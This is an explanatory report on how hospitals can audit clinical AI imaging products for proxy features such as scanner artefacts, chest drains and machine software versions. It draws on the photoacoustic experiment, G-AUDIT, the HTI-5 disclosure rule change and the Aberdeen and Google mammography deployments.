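# Auditing clinical AI models for proxy features when the vendor's training data is unavailable

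## What a proxy feature is and what a buyer can test

Hospitals buy software that reads X-rays, scans or patient records and reports how likely a disease is. A developer builds the underlying model from past cases, each with a label such as "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". Training adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Besides signs of the disease, the network can use anything else in the input that correlates with the label, such as the make of the scanner, the way one hospital positions its patients or a treatment already under way. A model that depends on these features may do well in the developer's own test and fail at another hospital. The buyer usually has to audit the model without access to its training data or internal workings.

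An experiment with photoacoustic imaging illustrates the mechanism. This technique uses laser pulses to make tissue emit ultrasound, which is used to map the blood and its oxygen. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examined four machines of one commercial model and found that each left its own marks in the images. On one, broken sensors produced streaks; on another, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The team wrote a five-step correction that removed much of the visible marking, then trained a network to tell apart the two machines that had recorded patients. On the corrected images, the network reached an AUC of 1.0. AUC is the probability that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other, and 0.5 is chance. With patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about one per cent of the image,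 the AUC was still 0.98 when the network had all six wavelengths of light.

The same images then served to train models for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Every training set held 96 people, half of them diseased and half of them from each machine. The team varied only how machine and disease went together, and measured that link with the phi coefficient:

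φ = (N(A, diseased) · N(B, healthy) − N(B, diseased) · N(A, healthy)) / √(N(A) · N(B) · N(diseased) · N(healthy))

N(A, diseased) is the number of diseased people whom machine A recorded, and the other N terms follow the same pattern. A φ of 0 means there is no link between machine and disease status. A φ of 1 or −1 means one machine recorded all the diseased people and the other recorded all the healthy people.

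With the link between disease and machine at half strength, 36 of the 48 diseased people in the training data came from one machine and 36 of the 48 healthy people came from the other. In the supplement, Bender and colleagues report that the resulting model had an AUC of 0.82 on test patients with the same link, 0.68 on patients without it and 0.34, worse than guessing, when the link was fully reversed. The model trained with a complete link scored 1.00, 0.50 and 0.00, so it had learned to detect the machine. Models trained without a link stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 throughout. A buyer who compared the half-strength model with one trained without a link, using data like the biased training set, would have picked the worse model because it scored 0.82 against 0.76. The test group had only 64 people, and the interval around the 0.34 runs from 0.16 to 0.54. The steady trend over nine strengths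 of the link is firmer evidence than any single figure. The two machines also belonged to different versions of the product, which may account for part of the effect.

*Acquisition artefacts* are traces that the recording process leaves in the data through the device, its settings, the processing software, positioning, labels or markings. A *proxy feature* is a property of the input that predicted the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. *Shortcut learning* occurs when a model learns to rely on proxy features during training. In the photoacoustic experiment, every training set contained the artefacts, but they became proxy features only when they were associated with the disease.

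*Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for searching datasets for such features, calls the two conditions *detectability* and *utility*. Detectability is how well a model could read the feature from the image, and utility is how much knowing the feature reveals about the label. Real signs of disease also have both, as *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) points out, so someone with clinical knowledge has to distinguish them from proxy features. People can't reliably judge detectability by looking at the images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists hospital site, scanner manufacturer and cues that people cannot see among the known shortcuts. Some proxy features, such as a doctor's order or a treatment, come from the patient's care rather than the recording.

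### Encoding, reliance and fragility

Claims about shortcut learning often rest on evidence for a different claim. Splitting a model f into two stages helps show the difference. The early layers g turn an image x into internal values z = g(x), and a last stage h turns these values into the output f(x) = h(z).

A model *encodes* a feature if the feature can be inferred from z with better than chance accuracy, as defined in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023). The usual test is to freeze g, attach a new last layer and train that layer to predict the feature, such as the patient's sex or the scanner. If it predicts better than chance, z contains the information, but h may not use it.

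*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) compares this procedure to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. Its example is a network that sorts coloured shapes by colour. A new last layer with different weights may be able to sort them by shape from the same internal values, even though shape plays no part in the decision about colour.

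Chest X-ray models that encode a patient's age about equally well can differ widely in how much their performance varies with age. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained many models to detect fluid around the lung and compared those that encoded age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed on average by 1.6% per decade of life when the training data had balanced the ages of sick and healthy patients, and by 47% when it had tied age to the disease. Similarly, the photoacoustic models' early and middle layers carried plenty of information about the machine even without a link in training, with little apparent effect on the final decision.

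*Reliance* concerns the output. A model relies on a feature if its output changes when the feature changes and the disease does not:

Δ(x) = f(x with artefact) − f(x without artefact), disease held fixed

Suppose a healthy patient scores 0.42 on one scanner and 0.57 on another. Then Δ is 0.15, and if the product reports every score above 0.5 as disease, the change of scanner has caused a false alarm. One such pair may be noise, so an auditor needs many pairs, and needs to check the spread of the differences as well as their average, because shifts up and down can cancel out. The last clause of the formula is the hardest to satisfy. Comparing average scores from two scanners with different patients does not give Δ, since one group may be sicker. Recording the same patient on both scanners comes closer. Editing an image does too, but the edit can change more than the auditor intended.

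A Δ can also come from *fragility*, meaning that the output changes because the input is unfamiliar, although the model never learned to link that input with disease. A crude edit or a scanner absent from the training data can cause this. How the auditor makes the change matters a good deal. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, used a generative model to show how chest X-rays and mammograms might have looked from another scanner, with the anatomy largely preserved. Performance on these images predicted performance on real data from outside the training setting much better than performance on classically perturbed images did. Even so, when performance drops on realistic "other scanner" images, the auditor can't tell whether the model learned to link that scanner with disease or was never trained on images from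 it.

The direction of Δ suggests whether the model relies on the proxy or is reacting to unfamiliar input. A learned link should push scores the same way in healthy and diseased cases, while an unfamiliar texture is more likely to scatter them. This is only a rule of thumb, because strange input can also lower every score at once. If the model is fragile, the hospital can keep it away from unfamiliar scanners, but this doesn't remove reliance on a proxy, which persists on the scanners best represented in its training data.

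### The chest drain

In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung can collapse. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a flexible tube that lets the air out and shows clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found a drain in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set of a large public X-ray collection (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites a share above 70% in other data.

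A chest drain is harder to judge than scanner noise, because patients with a drain really are more likely to have a pneumothorax. The drain still counts as a proxy feature here because of what the product is for. It marks a patient whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated, and a treated pneumothorax is usually benign, while an untreated one can kill. A detection tool is meant for patients without a drain, and on those patients the model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined did far worse than its overall AUC suggested. An audit therefore has to begin from the product's purpose.

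The drain also shows how hard it can be to hold the disease fixed. X-rays of one patient taken before and after the drain goes in differ in the amount of trapped air as well as in the drain itself. Comparing different patients is also difficult. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, by attaching small classifiers to its internal layers. In one public dataset, the classifiers on later layers gave patients labelled as having no pneumothorax higher confidence scores for the condition if they had a drain. This suggests that the model relies on the drain but doesn't prove it, since patients with a drain may still have remnants of the condition that the label leaves out.

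### Scores, thresholds and case mix

Many models compute a score, often between 0 and 1. The *threshold* is the score above which the product reports a case as positive. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the product reports as positive, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it reports as negative. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it involves no threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing models, but it can mislead an auditor. If a new scanner added 0.1 to every score, the order among that scanner's patients and their AUC would stay the same, while false alarms at a fixed threshold would rise. An auditor who computes one AUC per scanner can therefore miss a reliance on the scanner that doctors would notice within a week from the extra false alarms.

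*Case mix*, the make-up of a patient group by age, severity, other illness and similar traits, affects these figures even when a model uses no proxy feature. A hip fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 0.981 overall but 0.900 on subtle fractures, so a hospital with a higher proportion of subtle fractures will measure a lower sensitivity from the same software. Glocker and colleagues found that resampling the test data to balance traits such as age and disease frequency reduced the differences in error rates between patient groups but did not eliminate them. A fall in performance at a new hospital is therefore weak evidence of shortcut learning unless the comparison accounts for case mix.

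### What the buyer can see

How much of this a hospital can check depends on the access the vendor gives it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access for AI systems in general. For a clinical product, those levels are roughly as follows.

| Access | What the buyer gets | Use in testing for reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no outputs | The product's positive or negative call for each input | Shows Δ only where it carries a case across the threshold |
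| Scores | The number behind each call | Shows Δ for every case; allows AUC |
| Internal access | Weights, gradients and internal values as well | Adds tests of encoding and heatmaps based on gradients |
| Documents | Descriptions of training data, methods and the vendor's own tests | Suggests which features to test; measures nothing in the model |

The rows for yes/no outputs and scores both describe *query access*, in which the buyer can only submit inputs and read outputs. A shift of 0.15 in every score may change only a handful of yes/no outputs, so a buyer who sees only those outputs needs many more cases to detect the shift than one who sees the scores.

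Casper and colleagues consider queries alone a poor basis for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to cover, and the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum an audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. For proxy features, the two positions are partly compatible. An auditor who already suspects a particular feature needs only queries and suitable cases to measure Δ, but documents and internal access help the auditor work out which features to suspect.

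Buyers who get access to a model's internals seldom get its training data, and without that data they cannot measure a proxy feature's utility during training. A hospital can test whether the scanner is detectable by training its own network to recognise it from local images. It can also count how often scanner and disease occur together among its own patients. Neither result shows how strongly the two were associated in the vendor's data, and that association drives how much the model relies on the scanner. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) found that reliance on shortcuts depended on the strength of this association during training.

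The buyer also can't retrain the model, which rules out some tests and remedies that the developer could use. Brown and colleagues test for shortcut learning by training 125 versions of a model that encode a trait to different degrees and checking whether unfairness rises and falls with the strength of the encoding. The best remedy in Müller and Berens's comparison rebalances the training data and trains the network to keep disease and confounder separate in its internal values.

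Testing reliance directly remains possible, because whatever the training data taught the model now shows in its outputs. Bender and colleagues offer a simple piece of arithmetic for this. Take a test set with healthy and diseased people from both machines, and measure sensitivity on each machine separately. The sensitivity for any other mixture then follows:

Sensitivity = w · Sensitivity(A) + (1 − w) · Sensitivity(B)

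where w is the share of diseased patients whom machine A recorded. With a sensitivity of 0.9 on A and 0.5 on B, a test in which A recorded 80% of the diseased patients gives a respectable 0.82. At a hospital with the opposite proportions, the same model manages 0.58. The calculation needs only yes/no outputs and a record of which machine made each image. It assumes that the patients on the two machines are equally hard to diagnose, which is the problem of case mix again. It also leaves the cause unknown: a buyer may establish that the output follows the machine without ever learning which imbalance in the vendor's data put that dependence there.

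## What vendor documents and dataset audits can show

The vendor knows which hospitals and devices supplied its training cases, so its documents are the natural place to look for such an imbalance. An auditor would most like to see a table counting the diseased and healthy training cases from each hospital and device, and another giving the product's sensitivity and specificity for each. Regulators require vendors to document their products extensively, but mostly for other purposes, and one of the more useful US requirements ends in December 2026.

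### Device rules in the United States and Europe

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical devices for sale, including AI products, and for many of them it publishes a short summary of the device and the manufacturer's tests. If a product was tested in a clinical trial, the trial's registry entry is another public source. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* relays advice that practices about to buy a product should ask the vendor for the trial's registration number and main endpoint, ask whom the trial excluded, and check whether the tested patients resemble their own.

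AuntMinnie reports that a third of the radiology trials and 42% of the cardiovascular ones excluded pregnant patients. Almost all excluded children, and many left out people who don't speak English. Excluding a group may also exclude certain acquisition artefacts, because clinicians may use different equipment and routines for that group. A small child, for example, may need a different position and exposure settings for a chest X-ray. If the hospital then uses the product on children, the trial provides no figures for them, and a poor result could stem from case mix, unfamiliar input or a proxy feature.

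The research group MIT Critical Data proposes gathering evidence in stages, starting before clearance with tests on diverse existing data and ending with trials of at least 2,000 patients at several centres, with subgroups chosen in advance. Such trials would help most in finding proxy features if the subgroups included hospital and scanner as well as patient traits.

In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation requires vendors to keep monitoring their products' clinical performance after sale, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI* notes. A vendor with customers at many hospitals could learn from this monitoring whether its product does worse on certain scanners, but the buyer benefits only if the vendor shares what it finds. The article covers work by Antonissen and colleagues, who want validation at several centres under real working conditions and ask funding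 agencies to pay for independent studies. The EU's AI Act will add further duties for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed the dates when those duties take effect.

### Source attributes in health record software

A US rule went further for predictive tools inside health record software, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the certification programme for this software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programme. In survey data that ONC relies on, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified system in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

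Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes" describing that tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the rule's repeal. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them: the developer, the source of funding, the intended and out-of-scope uses, any use of specific demographic data, and descriptions of the training and test data. The software has had to present them in plain language, on screen or through a link. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label in a letter about ONC's plan to abolish the requirement.

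That plan became final on 28 October 2026, when the government published ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* describes the changes. From 28 December 2026, developers of certified software no longer have to support source attributes, give users access to them, or carry out risk management for their predictive tools. After many objections, ONC removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it still dropped the source attribute requirements.

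ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions during care. It also cited the cost of compliance, and it considers algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The claim about clinicians is plausible but matters little for a proxy-feature audit, which is not done during care. According to Nonalgorithmic, some public commenters said that a hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams are the ones who need the descriptions. Hospitals and clinicians also objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet the tools themselves, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. FDA device review only partly makes up for missing disclosures, because it does not cover many decision-support tools inside the health record.

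Vendors can still publish the descriptions, and a hospital can require them in its contract. A hospital that already uses such a tool can also save the current description before the vendor withdraws it. ONC has said it may address AI oversight again in its next rule, HTI-6, but it is unclear whether that would lead to new disclosure requirements.

### How much the published studies report

Published validation studies are another source, but they seldom report results by patient group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviews 545 studies of 252 radiology AI products on the market, found through PubMed and a register of health AI products. Only 77 of the studies (14%), covering 52 products (21%), gave both demographic details and an analysis by subgroup, according to Asia Research News'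 *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*.

The review looked at sex, age and ethnicity, so its count of 77 doesn't show how many studies break results down by scanner or hospital. Good results across sexes and age groups don't directly show how a product performs on different equipment. Demographic figures still have some indirect use, because a hospital's scanners often serve different patients. If a product does badly on elderly patients, and most of them go to one machine, the auditor knows to separate the effects of age and machine.

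Where a study does report subgroups, the groups may be small. The supplement to the review by Walston and colleagues includes the equation for the Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin of error on a share such as sensitivity:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured share, n is the number of cases behind it, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Suppose a product detects disease in 18 of 20 diseased patients imaged on one scanner. The measured sensitivity is 0.90, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.97. With 180 of 200, the interval would be 0.85 to 0.93. A vendor's table with 20 diseased cases per scanner can therefore show nearly equal sensitivities when the true ones differ by a clinically serious amount.

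### Why totals are not enough

Even a full description of the training data may leave out the fact that matters most. Suppose a vendor states that it trained on 1,000 images, 800 from hospital A and 200 from hospital B, and that 300 of them showed the disease. These totals are compatible with very different links between hospital and disease:

| Diseased from A | Diseased from B | φ | What the model could learn about hospital B |
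|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 0.33 | An image from B means no disease |
| 240 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 0 | Nothing useful |
| 100 of 800 | 200 of 200 | −0.76 | An image from B means disease |

The photoacoustic experiment is a real case of this. One of its models learned nothing about the machine and another learned only about the machine, but a document that gave only the totals of the training sets would have been the same for both.

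For two hospitals, the missing cross-table of labels by site contains only four counts, which reveal no patient's record and very little about the vendor's methods. A buyer who can get only one thing from the vendor should ask for this table, broken down by site and by device, rather than a longer prose description. The table can cover only the properties that the vendor recorded. If nobody noted which X-rays showed a chest drain, for example, it can't show how drains relate to the label.

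### Scoring a dataset's attributes with G-AUDIT

Someone who holds the data can do more than count. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, presents G-AUDIT, a procedure that extends the earlier *Data AUDIT* from images to text and tables. For each case, G-AUDIT needs the input, the label and a list of attributes, such as the patient's age, the clinic or the year of the recording. It scores each attribute for utility and detectability.

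Utility takes no model at all, only the list of labels and attributes. G-AUDIT measures it as mutual information:

Utility = MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures in bits how uncertain the label is before the attribute is known. H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The photoacoustic training data had equal numbers of diseased and healthy people, so H(Y) is 1 bit. When the link between machine and disease was at half strength, knowing the machine left 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the utility was 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. G-AUDIT also corrects for chance, because an attribute with many categories can look informative by luck.

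Measuring detectability does require training. The auditor divides the data into several parts, trains a network on all but one of them to predict the attribute A from the input, and uses it to predict the attribute for the part left out. The auditor repeats this for each part, so that every case has a prediction Â from a network that did not train on it. Detectability is the mutual information between A and Â.

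If one camera recorded mostly cancers, a network could guess the camera by recognising the cancer, and the camera would seem detectable even if it left no trace in the image. For tasks in which the disease affects the image, G-AUDIT therefore trains one network on the malignant cases and another on the benign ones, so that neither can use the diagnosis to guess the camera.

Separating the data by outcome would mislead the audit where the input describes causes of the outcome, as when predicting death in intensive care. Injury and disease can both kill. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a severe disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated among patients in general. Separating the data would make the two look related, so G-AUDIT keeps the data together for such tasks. The auditor has to decide which situation applies, or run both versions. On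 the medical text data, the two versions differed little.

The main image test used ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images for training, with the diagnoses reduced to malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
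| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's original dimensions score highest on both measures. They have nothing to do with cancer, but the authors suggest that they are proxies for the camera or the clinic. The networks could infer the original height even though every picture had been resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Age has fair utility, as expected for a disease that becomes more common with age, but the networks could barely infer it from the pictures. Skin colour was easier to infer but had no utility, which makes it an unlikely shortcut in this collection. A model trained on the collection could still perform worse on some skin colours if it saw too few examples of them.

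The paper also reports results from the usual encoding test. Sex had an F1 score of 0.77 and age 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who relied on encoding alone would have ranked sex well above age, although knowing the sex barely helps predict the label.

It's hard to tell whether a utility of 0.05 matters, and the scores aren't easily comparable between datasets, so G-AUDIT has an optional step that converts them into a possible loss of AUC. The auditor adds an artificial artefact to the data, such as a visible watermark, and makes it agree with the label in a chosen share of cases. The auditor then trains a model on this data and tests it twice, once with the watermark related to the label as it was in training and once with the relation reversed. Repeating this for different shares gives a curve of AUC loss against utility, which the auditor uses to estimate the possible loss for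 each real attribute. For the leading attributes in the skin images, this was about 0.2.

This worst-case estimate assumes that the model can detect the attribute perfectly and that the new hospital has the opposite pattern to the training data, which will rarely happen in full. The estimate is most useful as a warning against dismissing small utilities.

In the other datasets, too, the most suspect attributes were often by-products of care. In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. In doctors' notes, clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. However, specialty can itself act as a proxy for race and sex, since all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the children's patients were Black.

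*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* claims that G-AUDIT would have found known shortcuts, such as chest drains and watermarks, automatically. This holds only if somebody has recorded them, because the procedure scores only the attributes it is given. In the test on skin images, it excluded every image with a missing attribute. It also scores each attribute separately, so it can miss two that reveal the label only in combination.

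### Methods that need the vendor's model or training set

G-AUDIT identifies attributes that a model could exploit. A developer can test whether a model does exploit one with ShorT, the shortcut test by Brown and colleagues. ShorT gives the network a second output, which predicts a trait such as age from the same internal values used for the diagnosis. During training, the developer scales the correction signal that flows back from this output to the shared layers. A positive factor makes those layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them encode it less strongly. The developer trains models with many different factors and compares them. A performance gap between age groups that widens as the encoding gets stronger suggests a shortcut, while a gap that stays the same probably has another cause.

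This design is strong because it deliberately changes the encoding, whereas an ordinary encoding test only observes it. A hospital cannot retrain the vendor's model, and it would learn little about that model by training others on its own cases, because the vendor used different cases with different imbalances. The vendor could run ShorT and share the resulting plot, or run G-AUDIT and share two numbers per attribute, without releasing any patient data. The buyer would then have to trust that the vendor tested the version it sells and included attributes likely to produce unfavorable results.

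Boland and colleagues (2024) look at the network layer at which a prediction settles. This requires access to the model's internals, so a buyer with only query access cannot use the method.

### Running G-AUDIT on the buyer's own test data

G-AUDIT itself works on any labelled dataset, including the cases that a hospital has collected to test a product. There it can show whether a good test result would mean anything. Suppose a hospital assembles 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 with the disease and 800 without. A portable machine, which staff wheel to the beds of the sickest patients, made 140 of the diseased images and 160 of the healthy ones. The utility of the machine is then about 0.13 bits. Now imagine a model that ignores the lungs altogether and reports disease whenever it recognises the portable machine. Its sensitivity is 140/200, or 0.70, and its specificity is 640/800, or 0.80. Its AUC,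 with ties counted as half, is the average of the two:

AUC from the machine alone = (0.70 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.75

A product's score of 0.85 on this test set might come from features of the lungs, or much of it might come from differences between the machines that took the images. Before buying anything, the hospital can do this calculation in a spreadsheet for every attribute it has on file.

Measuring detectability takes more work, though not much by the field's standards. The skin test used ResNet18, a fairly small standard network pretrained on everyday photographs and then fine-tuned in ten passes through the data. A few hundred local images may still be too few. If the hospital's network fails to detect which scanner was used, the vendor's larger network, trained on far more images, may still have been able to detect it. High detectability is therefore a firmer result than low detectability.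 The intensive-care data support this, since the scores varied with the type of model used for prediction, and the paper suggests using several models of different complexity.

Local detectability is also a better guide to the vendor's data than local utility. Detectability depends largely on the traces a device leaves in its images, and devices of the same make often leave similar traces at other hospitals. Utility depends on which patients were imaged on which device, which can differ completely between hospitals. The buyer should therefore choose which possible proxy features to investigate mainly by their detectability and its own knowledge of clinical routine, and use local utility to judge the test set.

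A local utility near zero makes the local test more informative, because a model that relies on the scanner then gets no help from it, as with the photoacoustic models tested on patients without the link. Where the local link is strong and runs in the same direction as the vendor's, the test will overstate the product's performance. This is quite likely with portable machines, which most hospitals use for their sickest patients.

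The ranking depends only on the data and the label, so a hospital choosing between several products for the same task needs to compute it only once. It would also be the same for a sound model and for one that predicts from the scanner alone. To tell them apart, the hospital has to run its cases through the product and compare the outputs.

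## Comparing results across sites, scanners and software versions

With only query access, a hospital can begin by running the product on local cases, without acting on its output, and keeping a log. Each row should include the date, the site, the scanner's make, model and software version, the product's own version, its score and its positive or negative call. Staff add the diagnosis once it is known. The hospital can then split the log by site, scanner or version and compare the distribution of scores, the share of positive calls, the sensitivity and the specificity.

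Breast screening suits this kind of comparison, because programmes X-ray large numbers of women on a fixed schedule and later learn which of them had cancer. In the UK, two people read each woman's images, and further readers settle disagreements. The *recall rate* is the share of women whom a reader, human or AI, would call back for more tests:

Recall rate = prevalence · sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) · (1 − specificity)

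A UK screening round finds cancer in about 0.8% of women, so these women account for at most 0.8 percentage points of the recall rate. The other recalls are false alarms. A hospital can therefore notice a rise in false alarms within weeks, before it knows any diagnoses. Sensitivity takes far longer to measure because 1,000 screens include only about eight of these cancers.

The scores can give an even earlier warning, because they may drift towards the threshold before many calls change.

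### The Aberdeen software upgrade

In 2023, researchers in Aberdeen reported a test of Mia, a CE-marked commercial mammography product from Kheiron Medical Technologies. Mia uses the four standard X-ray views to produce a score between 0 and 1, and the vendor's preset threshold was 0.1117. The sample was 55,916 screening visits between April 2016 and March 2019, all on five Hologic machines of the same model, the Selenia Dimensions. Some co-authors worked for Kheiron, but the company ran the software without seeing the outcomes, and health data scientists at the university analysed the results.

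Mia had a high AUC of 0.95, but at the preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. It flagged 438 of the 450 cancers that screening had found, along with nearly half of the healthy women.

The vendor had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but had not evaluated it on this model of machine. The vendor used a set of local cases with outcomes to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938. The team plotted the recall rate at that threshold over time and found that it jumped on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. The image headers, which store technical details of each recording, showed that each machine's software had changed from version 1.7 to 1.8 on the date of its jump. Mia had not changed, and the fifth machine, a mobile unit, did not get the upgrade during the study.

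Under version 1.7, the monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2%. Under version 1.8, it ranged from 23.8% to 38.6%, roughly three times as high. The highest rate comes from a month with 223 women, of whom Mia would have recalled 86. Its margin of error is about plus or minus 6 percentage points, so a single month of data was enough to reveal the jump. Those women would have had about two cancers among them, far too few to estimate sensitivity.

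The vendor then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. So few cancers had turned up since the upgrade that the vendor needed 35 extra cancer cases from one machine to do this. The team compared the thresholds on 45,444 screens that had played no part in setting them:

| Reader | Cancers flagged, of 303 | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
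| Mia, preset threshold | 298 (98.3%) | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 277 (91.4%) | 87.6% | 13.0% |
| First human reader | 261 (86.1%) | 95.2% | 5.4% |

The study's headline figure is a fall in the recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%. The first rate comes from the full sample and the second from this smaller one, but that makes little difference. Recalibration avoided about 16,000 recalls, but the new threshold missed 21 cancers that the preset one would have caught. The 13.0% recall rate is still above the UK limit of 9% for double reading. The team concluded that Mia would work best alongside a human reader.

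### Why the upgrade is good evidence, and of what

If the researchers had instead compared Aberdeen with another hospital that still used version 1.7, differences in the women's ages, the share attending for the first time, the X-ray dose or the way staff position the breast might have explained a higher recall rate. In Aberdeen, the same service screened women from the same region on the same machines, and the known change was the software. The staggered dates also help, because a change in who attended screening would probably have affected all the machines at once.

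The human readers' results provide a further check. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, and specificity barely changed, from 95.1% to 95.6%. If the women screened after the upgrade had been much harder to read, the human results should have got worse too. This comparison is weaker than recording the same patient twice because the women were different, but it is strong evidence that the upgrade raised Mia's scores.

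It is harder to say why the scores rose. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, describe the upgrade as a change in sharpness that people could hardly see. Mia may have learned sharpness as a proxy for cancer, if many of the cancers in the vendor's training data came from machines that produced sharp images and most of the healthy cases came from other machines. An upgrade that sharpened every image would then have raised every score. Another possibility is that there was no such link and the scores rose because the new texture was unlike the training images, which would make this a case of fragility. Both explanations predict the same jump on the same date. A table of the vendor's training labels by machine and software version would help to decide between them.

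The success of the new thresholds doesn't show what caused the error either. If scores rise by about the same amount in healthy and diseased women, a higher threshold corrects the error whatever its cause. An auditor can check whether the rise was even by calculating the AUC separately for each software version. A lower AUC after the upgrade would mean that Mia had also become worse at ranking diseased women above healthy ones, which no threshold can fix. And if Mia did learn to rely on sharpness, the new thresholds don't change that, so the next change in image processing could bring the problem back.

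### Variation in UK mammography equipment

Such changes are common. Mackenzie and colleagues asked 35 medical physics departments for the headers of routine test images, and 28 sent data from January 2023 to February 2024 on 498 mammography machines, most of those in the UK screening programme. Two to seven versions of control software and three to ten variants of image processing were in use on each of the seven models of machine. The dose setting on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard, and a higher dose gives a less noisy image. One screening unit had processing settings that no other Siemens machine in the survey shared.

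The team also followed 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024. At any time, the machines were running between two and six software versions. One version lasted ten years, while others were used for only a year or two. A vendor needs several years to collect training images and wait for follow-up, so a model may have been trained on images from versions that hospitals no longer use.

Mammography products are particularly vulnerable to these differences because they usually read images that the machine has already processed for human viewing. Mackenzie and colleagues argue that vendors should train on raw images, which contain more information and change less from one software version to the next, but hospitals rarely store them.

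The audit recorded settings but no AI scores, so it can't show which of the differences matter to any product. A buyer can use it mainly as a list of columns for the log: software version, processing variant, dose setting, anti-scatter grid and compression paddle. Those columns take some work to fill in because manufacturers store the processing details in different parts of the header, often as codes without a key, and headers can contain errors.

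Even in the best-known case, reports differ on which software version was involved. Mackenzie and colleagues link the Aberdeen jump in scores to Hologic version 1.10.0.412, whereas the Aberdeen team reported a change from 1.7 to 1.8. The changes in 1.10.0.412 included a higher dose for small breasts and an optional change to how the breast edge appears, so an auditor looking for the cause of the jump would check different things depending on which version was right.

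### Google's system in live use

A similar problem arose at London hospitals in a study that Google co-wrote. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammography system on stored images of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. The system then ran live at 12 sites belonging to two of those services and read 9,266 cases between November 2023 and February 2024, without influencing anyone's care.

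The team had chosen a threshold for each service from older images, mostly taken in 2016. After about two weeks of live use, the recall rates were well above target, so the team raised the thresholds:

| Service | AI recall, original threshold | First human reader, same period | AI recall, new threshold | First human reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

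The target was to stay within two percentage points of the first human reader. Service 1 barely met it after the change, while service 2 remained more than five points above. The AUC was 0.98 both on the stored images and in live use, so checking the AUC would not have revealed the problem.

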